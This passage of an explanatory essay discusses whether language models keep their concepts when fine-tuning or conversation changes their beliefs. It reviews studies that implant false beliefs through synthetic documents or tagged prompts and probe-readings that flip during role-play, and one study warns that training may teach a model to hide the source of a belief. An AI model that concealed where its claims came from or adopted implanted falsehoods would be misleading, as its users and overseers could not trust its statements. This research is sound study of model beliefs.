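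Even direct training caused little drift in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters. The gap between real and made-up entities fell from 83.8 points to 77.0 with direct training and to 79.5 with grafting. But the belief in Nexus Research was also weaker in this model, at about 75%, and the researchers tested only one variant, so the result may not mean that larger models are more stable.

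A tag at the start of every document, like the one in the gravity variant's training documents, also reduced the drift. In the directly trained Qwen variants, it lowered the average score for made-up entities from 59% to 28%, but also weakened the trained habits. The gravity variant therefore probably drifted less than these variants.

### Many false beliefs or a changed concept of being real?

A model that calls both Harry Potter and Orrenhaus Labs real may have acquired a false belief about each. The documents presented unfamiliar names as the names of real things, and the model may have inferred that most unfamiliar names refer to real things. But it may instead have acquired a looser concept of being real, which covers anything people write about, or just become more inclined to answer "real".

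Nutter and colleagues also used truth probes, which provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. They trained the probes on the unmodified model, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the same probes to the variants, using statements such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". The table compares the probes with the word probabilities, which here come from a smaller selection of entities. Higher scores mean the model seems to treat the entities as real.

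| Measure (Qwen3-14B) | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real entities, word probabilities | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Made-up entities, word probabilities | 6% | 60% | 23% |
| Real entities, probes | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Made-up entities, probes | 45% | 50% | 48% |

The gap between real and made-up entities shrank on both measures. In the word probabilities, it shrank because the made-up entities became much more credible, while the real ones stayed the same. In the probes, it shrank mainly because the real entities lost credibility, while the made-up ones gained only a little.

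None of the three explanations fits both results. If the model had come to believe that Orrenhaus Labs exists, the probes should have scored Orrenhaus Labs much higher. The same should have happened if the model's concept of being real had loosened, because Orrenhaus Labs would then count as real by the model's standards. If the model had only become inclined to answer "real", that would explain the word probabilities but not why the probes' scores for real entities fell.

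Fine-tuning might instead have made the old probes unreliable, as in the example of the swapped entries. Their AUC for telling real entities from unreal ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training and to 0.75 after grafting. A constant shift in the activations would not have caused this drop, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. The probes still worked on general statements in plain text, where their AUC stayed at about 0.97 or above in all four directly trained variants. When the researchers put the statements into a chat format, however, their AUC was roughly 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 in the unmodified model.

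The probes were also imperfect measures of existence, since they gave made-up entities an average score of 45% even in the unmodified model. One of the four statements they scored was that the entity exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend", which is as true of Harry Potter as of Marie Curie.

In Llama 3.3 70B, direct training reduced the probes' gap between real and made-up entities from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but the AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. Real entities still scored above made-up ones almost as often as before. The change seems more like lower confidence than a different concept of being real.

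Other changes also suggest general damage. Nutter and colleagues had the models choose between two items at a time from a list of 500 and measured how definite their preferences were, from 0 for pure chance to 100 for complete consistency. In Qwen, direct training lowered this score from 65 to 33, and grafting lowered it to 45. A concept of being real has no obvious connection with most of these choices, so a change in it would not explain the drop.

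The conclusions the model draws from something being real would be better evidence. If it calls the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* real and also expects the company to have employees and pay taxes, it probably has a false belief about the company. If it calls the company real without expecting any of this, it may be using "real" to express a different concept.

### Traces in unrelated text

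Minder and colleagues studied the bias that narrow training leaves in a model's activations. They used 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position.

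These average differences were easy to interpret. For a variant with false beliefs about baking cakes, a method that translates activations into words produced "culinary" and similar terms. When the researchers added the difference to the variant's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply turned into cake-baking instructions. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the variants, compared with 39% for an agent that could only exchange up to 50 messages with the models.

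A belief about cakes therefore left a trace in the model's activations on texts unrelated to cakes. Minder and colleagues describe this trace as a constant bias, which does not change how representations relate to one another. If *a* and *b* are the original model's activations for two texts and training adds the same vector *d* to both, the difference between them is still (*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *d*) = *a* − *b*. A holist who identifies concepts by their relations to each other would have no reason to count this as a change of concept, even though its spread to unrelated texts might seem to be what holism predicts. Representation shattering, by contrast, changes the distances between representations. The changes that Minder and colleagues averaged may also include a part that varies from text to text, which could affect concepts.

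Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias is a form of overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a variant can predict the documents better if it always favors that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the variant's activation that lies along the bias direction with the corresponding part of the original's activation. For example, if the bias lies along the first of two entries, the variant's activation is (5, 3) and the original's is (2, 4), then the new activation is (2, 3).

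This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the synthetic documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at it, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

Adding one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents in the training weakened the bias considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers for the gravity variant, so it should have little of this bias. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, produced little or no such bias.

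In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the bias but also weakened the implanted belief. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the belief weakened much less as the bias faded. In those two models, at least, most of the bias was not necessary for holding the belief.

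## Do separate conversations with the same model share concepts?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any difference between the gravity variant and the original might be a side effect of the training. Two conversations with the same model avoid this problem because they run on the same weights, even if one user puts the cube law in the prompt and the other doesn't mention gravity.

Two instances of the same model would respond alike to the same text, but they can have different concepts because they have read different texts. If one user explains the rules of an invented card game, that instance can reason about the game's special moves, and the other can't until someone explains the game to it too. Similarly, two people with equal talent for chess don't both have the concept of castling if only one of them has learned the game. A context can also change which concept a word expresses,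 as when a user announces that "gravity" will mean the tidal force for the rest of the conversation. It is less clear whether a context changes a model's concepts when it only persuades the model of something.

### What has the beliefs?

Two conversations contain two believers only if beliefs belong to something separate in each conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers treats each conversation as having its own believer, a virtual entity with quasi-beliefs. He uses that term to leave open whether models have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes that gravity follows a cube law if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Several machines may together run one such entity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though it runs on machines around the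 world.

On this view, the two users are talking to two entities, which can disagree about gravity as two people can. If beliefs belonged to the weights, there would be one believer who gave different users different answers. If beliefs belonged to the characters a model plays, a single conversation could contain two believers. The mechanics are what matter for comparing concepts, because they determine what two conversations have in common. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like.

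By most criteria, two conversations with the same model share the concept of gravity, for the same reasons that the original model and the gravity variant do. But they might represent things differently once they have diverged.

### A conversation that reverses a truth probe

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's representation of truth stays the same during a conversation. The paper uses the chat model Gemma 3 27B and two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have answers that should not depend on the conversation. Topic questions are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

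For each question, the researchers inserted "yes" and then "no" as the model's reply and recorded the activations at that word. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a probe on generic questions to separate the factual answers from the others.

This probe failed when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should reverse its answers, and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers to other generic questions as more factual than true ones. A similar probe for ethics also flipped. The factuality probe may have been detecting the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is usually also the true one. They therefore retrained it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the same direction had to separate true answers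 from false ones in both cases.

They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question *q*, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and Σ sums the differences over all questions. Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the factual answer to the question about qualia. Suppose "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores −1 before a conversation. The question then contributes 2 − (−1) = 3 to the margin. If "no" scores −2 and "yes" scores 0 afterwards, the question contributes −2 − 0 = −2, which is negative because "yes" now scores higher than "no". A constant shift in the activations would cancel out in the subtraction.

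The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ended by calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for the generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for the topic questions became negative.

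The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct by the researchers' standard.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
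| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The effect did not depend on who had written the conversation. When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the probe's readings flipped in much the same way. The effect was somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but they could not test that model on the conversations because it was no better than chance on the consciousness questions to begin with.

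In another experiment, Gemma read a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings flipped as the model took each side in turn. When the researchers added an exchange to the long chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for the chakra questions moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

Stories changed the model's readings much less than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its readings for questions on that topic hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more effect.

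Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role-play better than a change in what the model believes. A model that had come to believe it was conscious should not stop believing it whenever the other side of an argument speaks. They acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not show that the direction causes the model's answer.

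### Changed verdicts or a changed direction?

If the probe's direction still represents truth at the end of the chakras conversation, the model has reversed its verdicts about chakras. If the direction now represents something else, the verdicts may be unchanged, and the probe no longer measures them correctly.

The results on the generic questions suggest a change of verdict. If the direction had completely reversed its meaning, the scores on these questions would have flipped too, as they did with the simpler probe on opposite day. Part of their stability may come from how the researchers chose the layer to probe, because they preferred one where the generic questions still scored correctly in the conversations under study. But the contrast between generic and topic questions appeared in every layer where the researchers could read factuality reliably.

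A steering experiment gives some support to the idea that directions can change their meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the model answers. Pushing the activations along it in an empty context made the model more likely to answer "yes", but the same push after the chakras conversation made it more likely to answer "no". However, the reversal did not occur after the consciousness conversation, and the main experiments had used a different direction.

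The probe may also have been measuring what the current speaker believes rather than what is true. On opposite day, the speaker knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum but says that it can, whereas the character in the chakras conversation apparently means what it says. A direction for the speaker's opinion would therefore pass the opposite-day test but still flip when the model plays a sincere believer in chakras. It would also flip back and forth as the model switches between the two sides of an argument. More generic questions would not distinguish the speaker's opinion from the truth, just as they did not separate the two probes that agreed about Paris and Rome, because almost any speaker believes the correct answers to such questions.

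On this interpretation, the model represents different characters' opinions with the same direction, and its concept of truth doesn't change. A novelist can likewise write both sides of a quarrel without changing what "true" means.

The words in the questions might also have changed meaning, as "gravity" would if it came to mean the tidal force. During a long conversation about consciousness, the speakers might begin to use "experience" for any internal state that affects what a model says. The probe's score of "yes" as true would then be correct. A researcher could test for this by asking whether a thermostat has experiences.

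### Beliefs that depend on one line of the prompt

Long conversations differ in many ways besides the belief in question. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B so that its instances can differ by a single sentence in the prompt. They used a language model to write about 10,000 false facts, on topics from astronomy to video games, and to generate documents in which each fact is true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document after a system prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. The training data also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant.

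They then filled the tag with facts the model had never seen in training, and found that the training had taught it to adopt whatever the tag contained. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

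One tagged fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976, a version of OLMo trained in the same way replied that the confusion came from a 2006 rebranding of the company's Cupertino headquarters. The model invented this explanation, but it would make no sense if "Apple" now referred to a different company. The instance was evidently still talking about the company in Cupertino and had false beliefs about how it began.

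The trained model might have learned only to act as if the tagged facts were true. To check, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. Here it describes how the last layer's activation, from which the model computes its next word, changes with a middle layer's activation. The lens multiplies the middle activation by an approximation of this table and then applies the model's final step, which gives every token a score.

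Suppose each activation has two entries and the middle activation is (2, 1). If the table's rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), the estimated final activation is (1 × 2 + 0 × 1, 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1) = (2, 3). If the vector for "apple" is (1, 0) and the vector for "false" is (0, 1), their scores are 2 and 3, ignoring a rescaling step that real models apply. The lens would rank "false" above "apple", even if the model never wrote either word.

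Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers at the end of the tag, where the model has read the fact but not yet seen a question.

| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about that one false fact | 0.006 | – |
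| Trained on documents about a different false fact | 0.324 | – |
| Trained to believe whatever is in the tag | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model seems to represent a false fact as false as soon as it has read it, while the model trained on the tag does not. The researchers got the same result when they fitted a new lens on each trained model, in case training had made the lens fitted on the original model unreliable.

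When the system prompt contained false statements without the tag, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. With the tag, the trained models' counts fell almost to zero. So the training also made the models less likely to register falsehoods outside the tag. The models may have become more credulous in general, or the representations that normally bring up words like "false" may have weakened. A low count inside the tag is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it would be if the count outside the tag had stayed the same.

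The behavioural evidence has limits too. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for facts from two public datasets. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on tagged facts about 90% of the time but usually named the prompt as its source, so its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2. Rewarding the smaller model for using a fact without mentioning its source raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could have taught the model to hide the source without strengthening its belief.

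Two instances of the trained Qwen3-8B, one with the sentence about Apple and one without, have the same weights and nearly the same context, so any difference in belief depends on the activations that sentence produces. The training also preserved much of the model's distinction between real and invented entities. On a test adapted from Nutter and colleagues, the gap between the two was 0.94 in the original model and 0.84 in the model trained on the tag, compared with an average of 0.62 in models trained on documents about one false fact each. This makes a wholesale change of concepts less likely, although the test doesn't cover the concepts in the tagged facts.

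### What stays the same from one context to another

Activations differ between any two contexts, even when no disagreement is involved, so not every difference is a change of concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show how large the differences can be when the concept stays the same. They studied seven relations, such as being the opposite of something, in two Llama and two Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation and asked the model to continue the pattern. The prompts used open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions.

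They looked for the relation in the outputs of attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To find the heads that cause correct answers, they changed the examples in a prompt so that the pairs no longer showed the relation. For opposites, "hot → cold, big → small" might become "house → cold, eagle → small". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured whether the right answer became more likely. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is called a *function vector*.

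They also searched for attention heads that represent a relation the same way in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair among 1,050 prompts. They then ranked the heads by how well this similarity matched whether the two prompts shared a relation. The *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the highest-ranked heads.

In each model, the ten highest-ranked heads from one search included at most one of the ten highest-ranked from the other. A relation's function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by relation but still carried some information about the format.

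The two kinds of vector had different effects when the researchers used them for steering. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows how much each vector for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" or, if its main effect was to favour another token, which token that was.

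| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Mostly pieces of French words | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

Two instances that answer the same question about opposites, one in each format, therefore rely on quite different function vectors. Still, it would be odd to conclude that they have different concepts of an opposite. A theorist who identifies concepts by their conceptual role can explain this by saying that the role includes using the relation in many formats, and that several mechanisms fill that role together. If so, comparing only the activations that drive the answer in each conversation will reveal differences even when the concept is the same.

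The concept vector could strengthen a relation that the prompt already contained, but it had little effect when the prompt gave no examples, so equating it with the concept would be too simple. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the attention heads it comes from may recognise a relation that other heads then apply, or may be a backup that is rarely needed.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measures how context changes models' representations of about 1,000 words. The researchers put each word in a neutral prompt, which asks the model to think of the concept, and in prompts that bring up its category, how it looks and feels, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is the difference between its activations in two of these prompts. If every word had the same displacement,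 the words' relations to one another would stay the same.

The words moved in largely different directions, with the most common direction accounting for only 7% to 15% of the variation. More abstract words tended to move in less typical directions, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, although both correlations were modest. A change of context therefore alters the relations among a model's representations at least a little, even when the new context adds no claim about the world. A holist who counted every such alteration would have to say that a model's concepts change whenever the topic changes.

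These movements follow a pattern that different models share. Hu and colleagues compared models by relational similarity, which measures how closely two models agree in how they arrange representations relative to one another. It equals 1 when the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size. At corresponding layers, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 for the arrangement of words in the same context. Scores were much lower when the researchers scrambled the contexts.

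Hu and colleagues also used the pattern in one model to predict how concepts moved in another. For example, if "justice" moved in much the same direction as "freedom" and "duty" in Qwen, they would predict its movement in Llama mainly from how "freedom" and "duty" moved in Llama. These predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled data.

Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each concept differently. Their evidence for consistency comes from comparing different models in the same context, so it does not show that one model keeps the same relations in different contexts. It does suggest that models learn how a concept adapts to context as part of learning the concept. If so, two conversations can share a concept even when its representation has moved, as long as the same text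 would have moved it in the same way in both. Two instances of one model always meet this condition. But the study used base models, English words and short prompts without false claims, so its results may not extend to a long conversation in which a model adopts a role.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts as a text gradually changes. They gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They treated the ratings as a path through a space of emotions. In one story, the path moved from happiness towards sadness when the hero fell into a hole and found frightened creatures there, then back when he rescued them.

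Probes on the model's activations predicted the ratings for stories they had not been trained on. So the directions for happiness and sadness seem to have kept their meanings across stories while the model's judgement changed. The distances between emotions in the activations also closely matched those in the ratings, with a correlation of 0.92. Adding a vector for happiness to the activations moved the path towards the happy part of the space.

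This is a clear example of belief change without concept change, because the position moves within a space that stays the same. It is also an easy case, since nothing in a story that turns sad should change how a model represents sadness. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that stories barely affected the truth probe. Directions seem to keep their meaning more reliably when a model reads about something than when it takes part in a conversation as one of the characters.

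### Beliefs about "I"

Two instances of the same model can seem to disagree when they don't. If one says "I am talking to a physicist" and the other says "I am talking to a novelist", both can be right, just as two people can be when one says "I am in Paris" and the other says "I am in Rome". Both instances follow the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but the speakers are different, so neither denies what the other asserts.

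It is unclear what the rule picks out when the speaker is a model. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) trained five open models to identify "I" with one of several things, including the weights, the running process and the model's goals. The training dialogues stated what the model was and what would count as its end, without expressing any preferences. The models were then asked whether another deployment with the same weights, context and goals was the same self. Without this training, they answered yes less than 1% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights answered yes 70% of the time, and those trained to identify with the running process never did.

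Suppose one instance of a model says "I have been asked about gravity today" and another says that it has not. Both may be right if "I" refers to the conversation, but if it refers to the weights they share, they contradict each other and the second is wrong. A model's statements about itself don't settle which reading is correct, since Hao and Ho were able to change them with 1,200 short dialogues. But a researcher can avoid the problem by asking about a named model or conversation.

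If one copy of a model says "I am conscious" and another says "I am not", they may not be contradicting each other, since "I" could refer to the character or the conversation. They do disagree if each takes its claim to hold for every copy of the model, and asking "Are copies of this model conscious?" would show whether they do. Lampinen and colleagues asked "Do you experience qualia?", where "you" might refer to Gemma before the conversation and to the character it was playing afterwards. Part of the reversal could then come from a change in what "you" refers to, with no change in the concept of experience or in any belief about Gemma. That would not explain a reversed answer to a question about chakras.

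## Must meaning be assigned to the whole system?

A strict meaning holist counts every difference in belief as a difference in concepts. By that standard, a variant that disagrees with the original model only about the oven temperature for cakes has a different concept of gravity. Few philosophers find this plausible, but the argument for it starts from premises that many of them accept.

### The argument for holism

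The argument, whose core the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in a similar form, runs as follows:

1. Some of the inferences a thinker makes with a concept help determine which concept it is.
2. No principled line separates these inferences from the rest.
3. So all the inferences a thinker makes with a concept help determine which concept it is.
4. Every change of belief changes some inferences, and chains of inference link every concept to every other.
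5. So every change of belief changes every concept.

The starting point is modest. Someone who never inferred "Bob is dead" from "Ann killed Bob" would hardly have the concept of killing.

W. V. Quine is the source of the claim that no principled line separates beliefs that define a concept from beliefs that merely use it. In 1951 he attacked the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone (such as "All bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on the facts. Quine argued that nobody can explain what makes a sentence analytic without using notions, such as sameness of meaning, that need the same explanation. He also held that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravitation and inferred that an unseen planet, Neptune, was pulling on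 it. When Mercury strayed, physicists eventually gave up the law. If people can revise any belief under enough pressure from evidence, it is hard to say which beliefs define a concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chain of inferences that links "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia". With enough such links, a new belief about squirrels would slightly change the concept of Australia.

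The argument for holism has two weak points. First, some inferences might matter a great deal to a concept and others hardly at all, even if there is no sharp boundary between them, just as some people are children and others are adults although no principled line separates the two. Second, even if a concept depends on every inference, it need not change whenever one of them does. The winner of an election depends on all the votes, yet changing one vote rarely changes the winner. A holist must also show that two different sets of inferences never yield the same concept, which requires a theory of how inferences determine concepts.

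### If every belief counts

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against holism by pointing to its consequences. If concepts were this unstable, nobody could change their mind, as in the example about dogs, and nobody could tell anyone else anything new. To do that, two people would have to mean the same thing by their words, and under holism this would require them to share all their beliefs already.

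Assigning meaning to the whole system would also create a problem for reasoning. Suppose the gravity variant works out for the first time that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes sixteen years to orbit. Accepting this conclusion would give the variant a new belief about planets, and therefore a new concept of a planet. The word "planet" would then mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion, so the reasoning would be invalid.

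Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferential roles do not combine as meanings do. The meaning of "pet fish" should depend on the meanings of "pet" and "fish". People infer from "it is a pet fish" that it weighs less than three ounces, but this doesn't follow from its being a pet or from its being a fish. Ned Block replied that the role of "pet" can include the inference "if it is a fish, it weighs less than three ounces". Excluding that inference assumes that only some inferences count toward meaning, which holists deny. The objection from instability is more serious because it doesn't rest on that assumption.

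Strict holism has another drawback for comparing models. It implies that neither a variant with one false belief about a golfer nor one retrained to use "gravity" for a brand of shoes shares any concepts with the original model. A holist may accept this and say that, strictly speaking, no two thinkers ever share a concept. But only the first variant can still discuss gravity with the original model, and the holist needs another way to describe that difference.

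### Stopping the spread

Fodor and Lepore concluded that inferences do not help determine concepts at all. They were atomists, who hold that each concept has its content independently of the others, usually through a causal connection with what it refers to. If reference alone determines content, the two models could share the concept of gravity and still disagree about it. But atomists have trouble with words like "unless" and "of", which do not name anything that could cause people to use them. They also have to explain mistakes. If "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat", then a fox that someone mistakes for a cat at night seems to count as a cat. Atomists have proposed several ways to exclude such cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they do not agree on which is most promising.

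Molecularists tie each concept to a small set of others, for instance "kill" to "cause" and "die". To answer Quine, they have to explain why those connections are special, and many philosophers have become more optimistic that this is possible. The proposal works best for logical words, since a person who refuses to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" seems not to understand "and". No inference is as clearly required for understanding "gravity". Even "gravity is a force", which once seemed certain, is doubtful in Einstein's theory. Critics such as Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson argue that a competent speaker can coherently doubt the inferences that molecularists propose.

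For Akeel Bilgrami, which inferences count towards a concept depends on the context. People have very different beliefs about sugar, but when one offers another sugar for their coffee, only beliefs about its sweetness, colour and texture matter, and both probably agree about those. This view explains everyday communication better than it explains disagreement. When the two models discuss planetary orbits, the exponent in the law of gravity is relevant, and they disagree about it. Bilgrami could count only the beliefs both sides share, but the variant's answers about orbits depend on the cube law, so a concept that left out that belief would be less useful for explaining what the variant does.

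In two-factor theories like Block's, a change in belief can alter a concept's *narrow* content, its role inside the thinker, without altering its *wide* content, what it refers to. If the original model and the variant both refer to gravity, one of them is wrong about the exponent, however much their narrow contents differ. Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors together, and why something couldn't have the role of "water" while referring to the number four. That is a fair question for a general theory of meaning, but it is less pressing for models trained on the same text, because the same history of use gave "gravity" its reference and shaped its role.

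Rapaport, who defends holism, thinks the wide factor is unnecessary. He argues that a thinker has no access to the relation between its words and the world, so that relation cannot explain how the thinker understands its own language. This may be right about understanding, but a researcher comparing two models looks at them from outside and can consider both factors.

Robert Brandom proposes that concepts depend on the inferences people *should* make, which vary much less than those they do make. Both models should infer that the distant planet takes eight years to orbit, so the variant would have the same concept but reason badly with it. A little instability remains, because if the price of gold rises above that of platinum, people should no longer infer that gold is cheaper per ounce, but the concept of gold has surely not changed.

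### Interpreting a whole agent

Philosophers also use "holism" for a different claim, made by Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, that an interpreter can only attribute beliefs and desires to an agent together. For example, a man who picks up an umbrella and wants to stay dry probably believes it will rain, but if he wants to get wet, he may believe that the umbrella leaks.

This claim does not make concepts unstable. After an agent changes its mind, the interpretation that fits it best may assign all the same concepts and one different belief, as Davidson's interpreter does with the gravity variant. Unlike the argument about inferences, which restricts the thinkers who can share a concept, interpretivism restricts what an investigator can conclude from one piece of evidence.

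In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers draws on this tradition to describe how researchers might interpret AI systems. Davidson had allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. In 1974 Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Chalmers proposes a computational version of this problem, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

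The aim would be a *thought log*, a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In Chalmers's simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, adopts that move as a goal and then makes it. A log would have to list only the most important attitudes, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it.

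Suppose a probe indicated instead that the chess program was sure the queen move would lose. That reading would make little sense if the program had the goal of winning and made the move anyway. An interpreter would suspect that the probe had failed, or that the program wanted something other than to win. Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of the nature of belief and desire that agents act in ways they believe will bring about what they want. If so, a probe cannot establish a belief without evidence about the system's goals and actions.

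We can still sometimes interpret a single state on its own. A codebreaker needs a lot of text to crack a cipher, but can then read short messages one at a time. Chalmers describes a study by Feng and colleagues that did something similar. They trained one probe to recognise names in a model's activations and another to recognise countries, then used a third to detect which name and country the model had linked. Together, the probes could recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". Like other probes, these need labelled examples and may stop working if the model is trained further.

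Sometimes no single interpretation fits a system's states well. When researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Eric Schwitzgebel uses the term "in-between believing" for people who neither definitely believe something nor definitely fail to, and Chalmers suggests applying the idea to models whose verdicts depend on the prompt. An interpretivist can describe the edited model this way without deciding whether its concept of Rome has changed.

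### Similarity in place of identity

The usual reply to the objection from instability is that people need only similar concepts to communicate, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore argued that this reply is circular. If two people have similar concepts of a cat because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, they must already have the same concepts of a mammal and a pet, which a strict holist cannot allow.

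A holist therefore needs a measure of similarity that does not assume shared concepts. Paul Churchland proposed treating each pattern of activity in a group of neurons as a point in a space, so that similar concepts are points that lie close together. Fodor and Lepore asked how one chooses the dimensions. If one dimension stands for blueness and another for height, the theorist must explain why these properties are basic and others are not, which brings back the line that Quine said nobody could draw. And if two brains have spaces with different dimensions, there is no defined distance between a point in one and a point in the other.

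In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) reply that the dimensions of a language model's space do not stand for properties like blueness. Researchers choose how many dimensions to use by testing how well the model performs. They can compare two spaces by looking at the relations among the points in each and ignoring the coordinates.

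Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and it represents *dog* as (1, 0), *wolf* as (0.8, 0.6) and *forest* as (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For *dog* and *wolf* it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the whole space is rotated by 90 degrees and one in which only *wolf* has moved, perhaps because the model was trained on many stories about wolves in forests.

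| | Original | After a quarter turn | After moving *wolf* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| *wolf* | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| *forest* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine of *dog* and *wolf* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of *wolf* and *forest* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of *dog* and *forest* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

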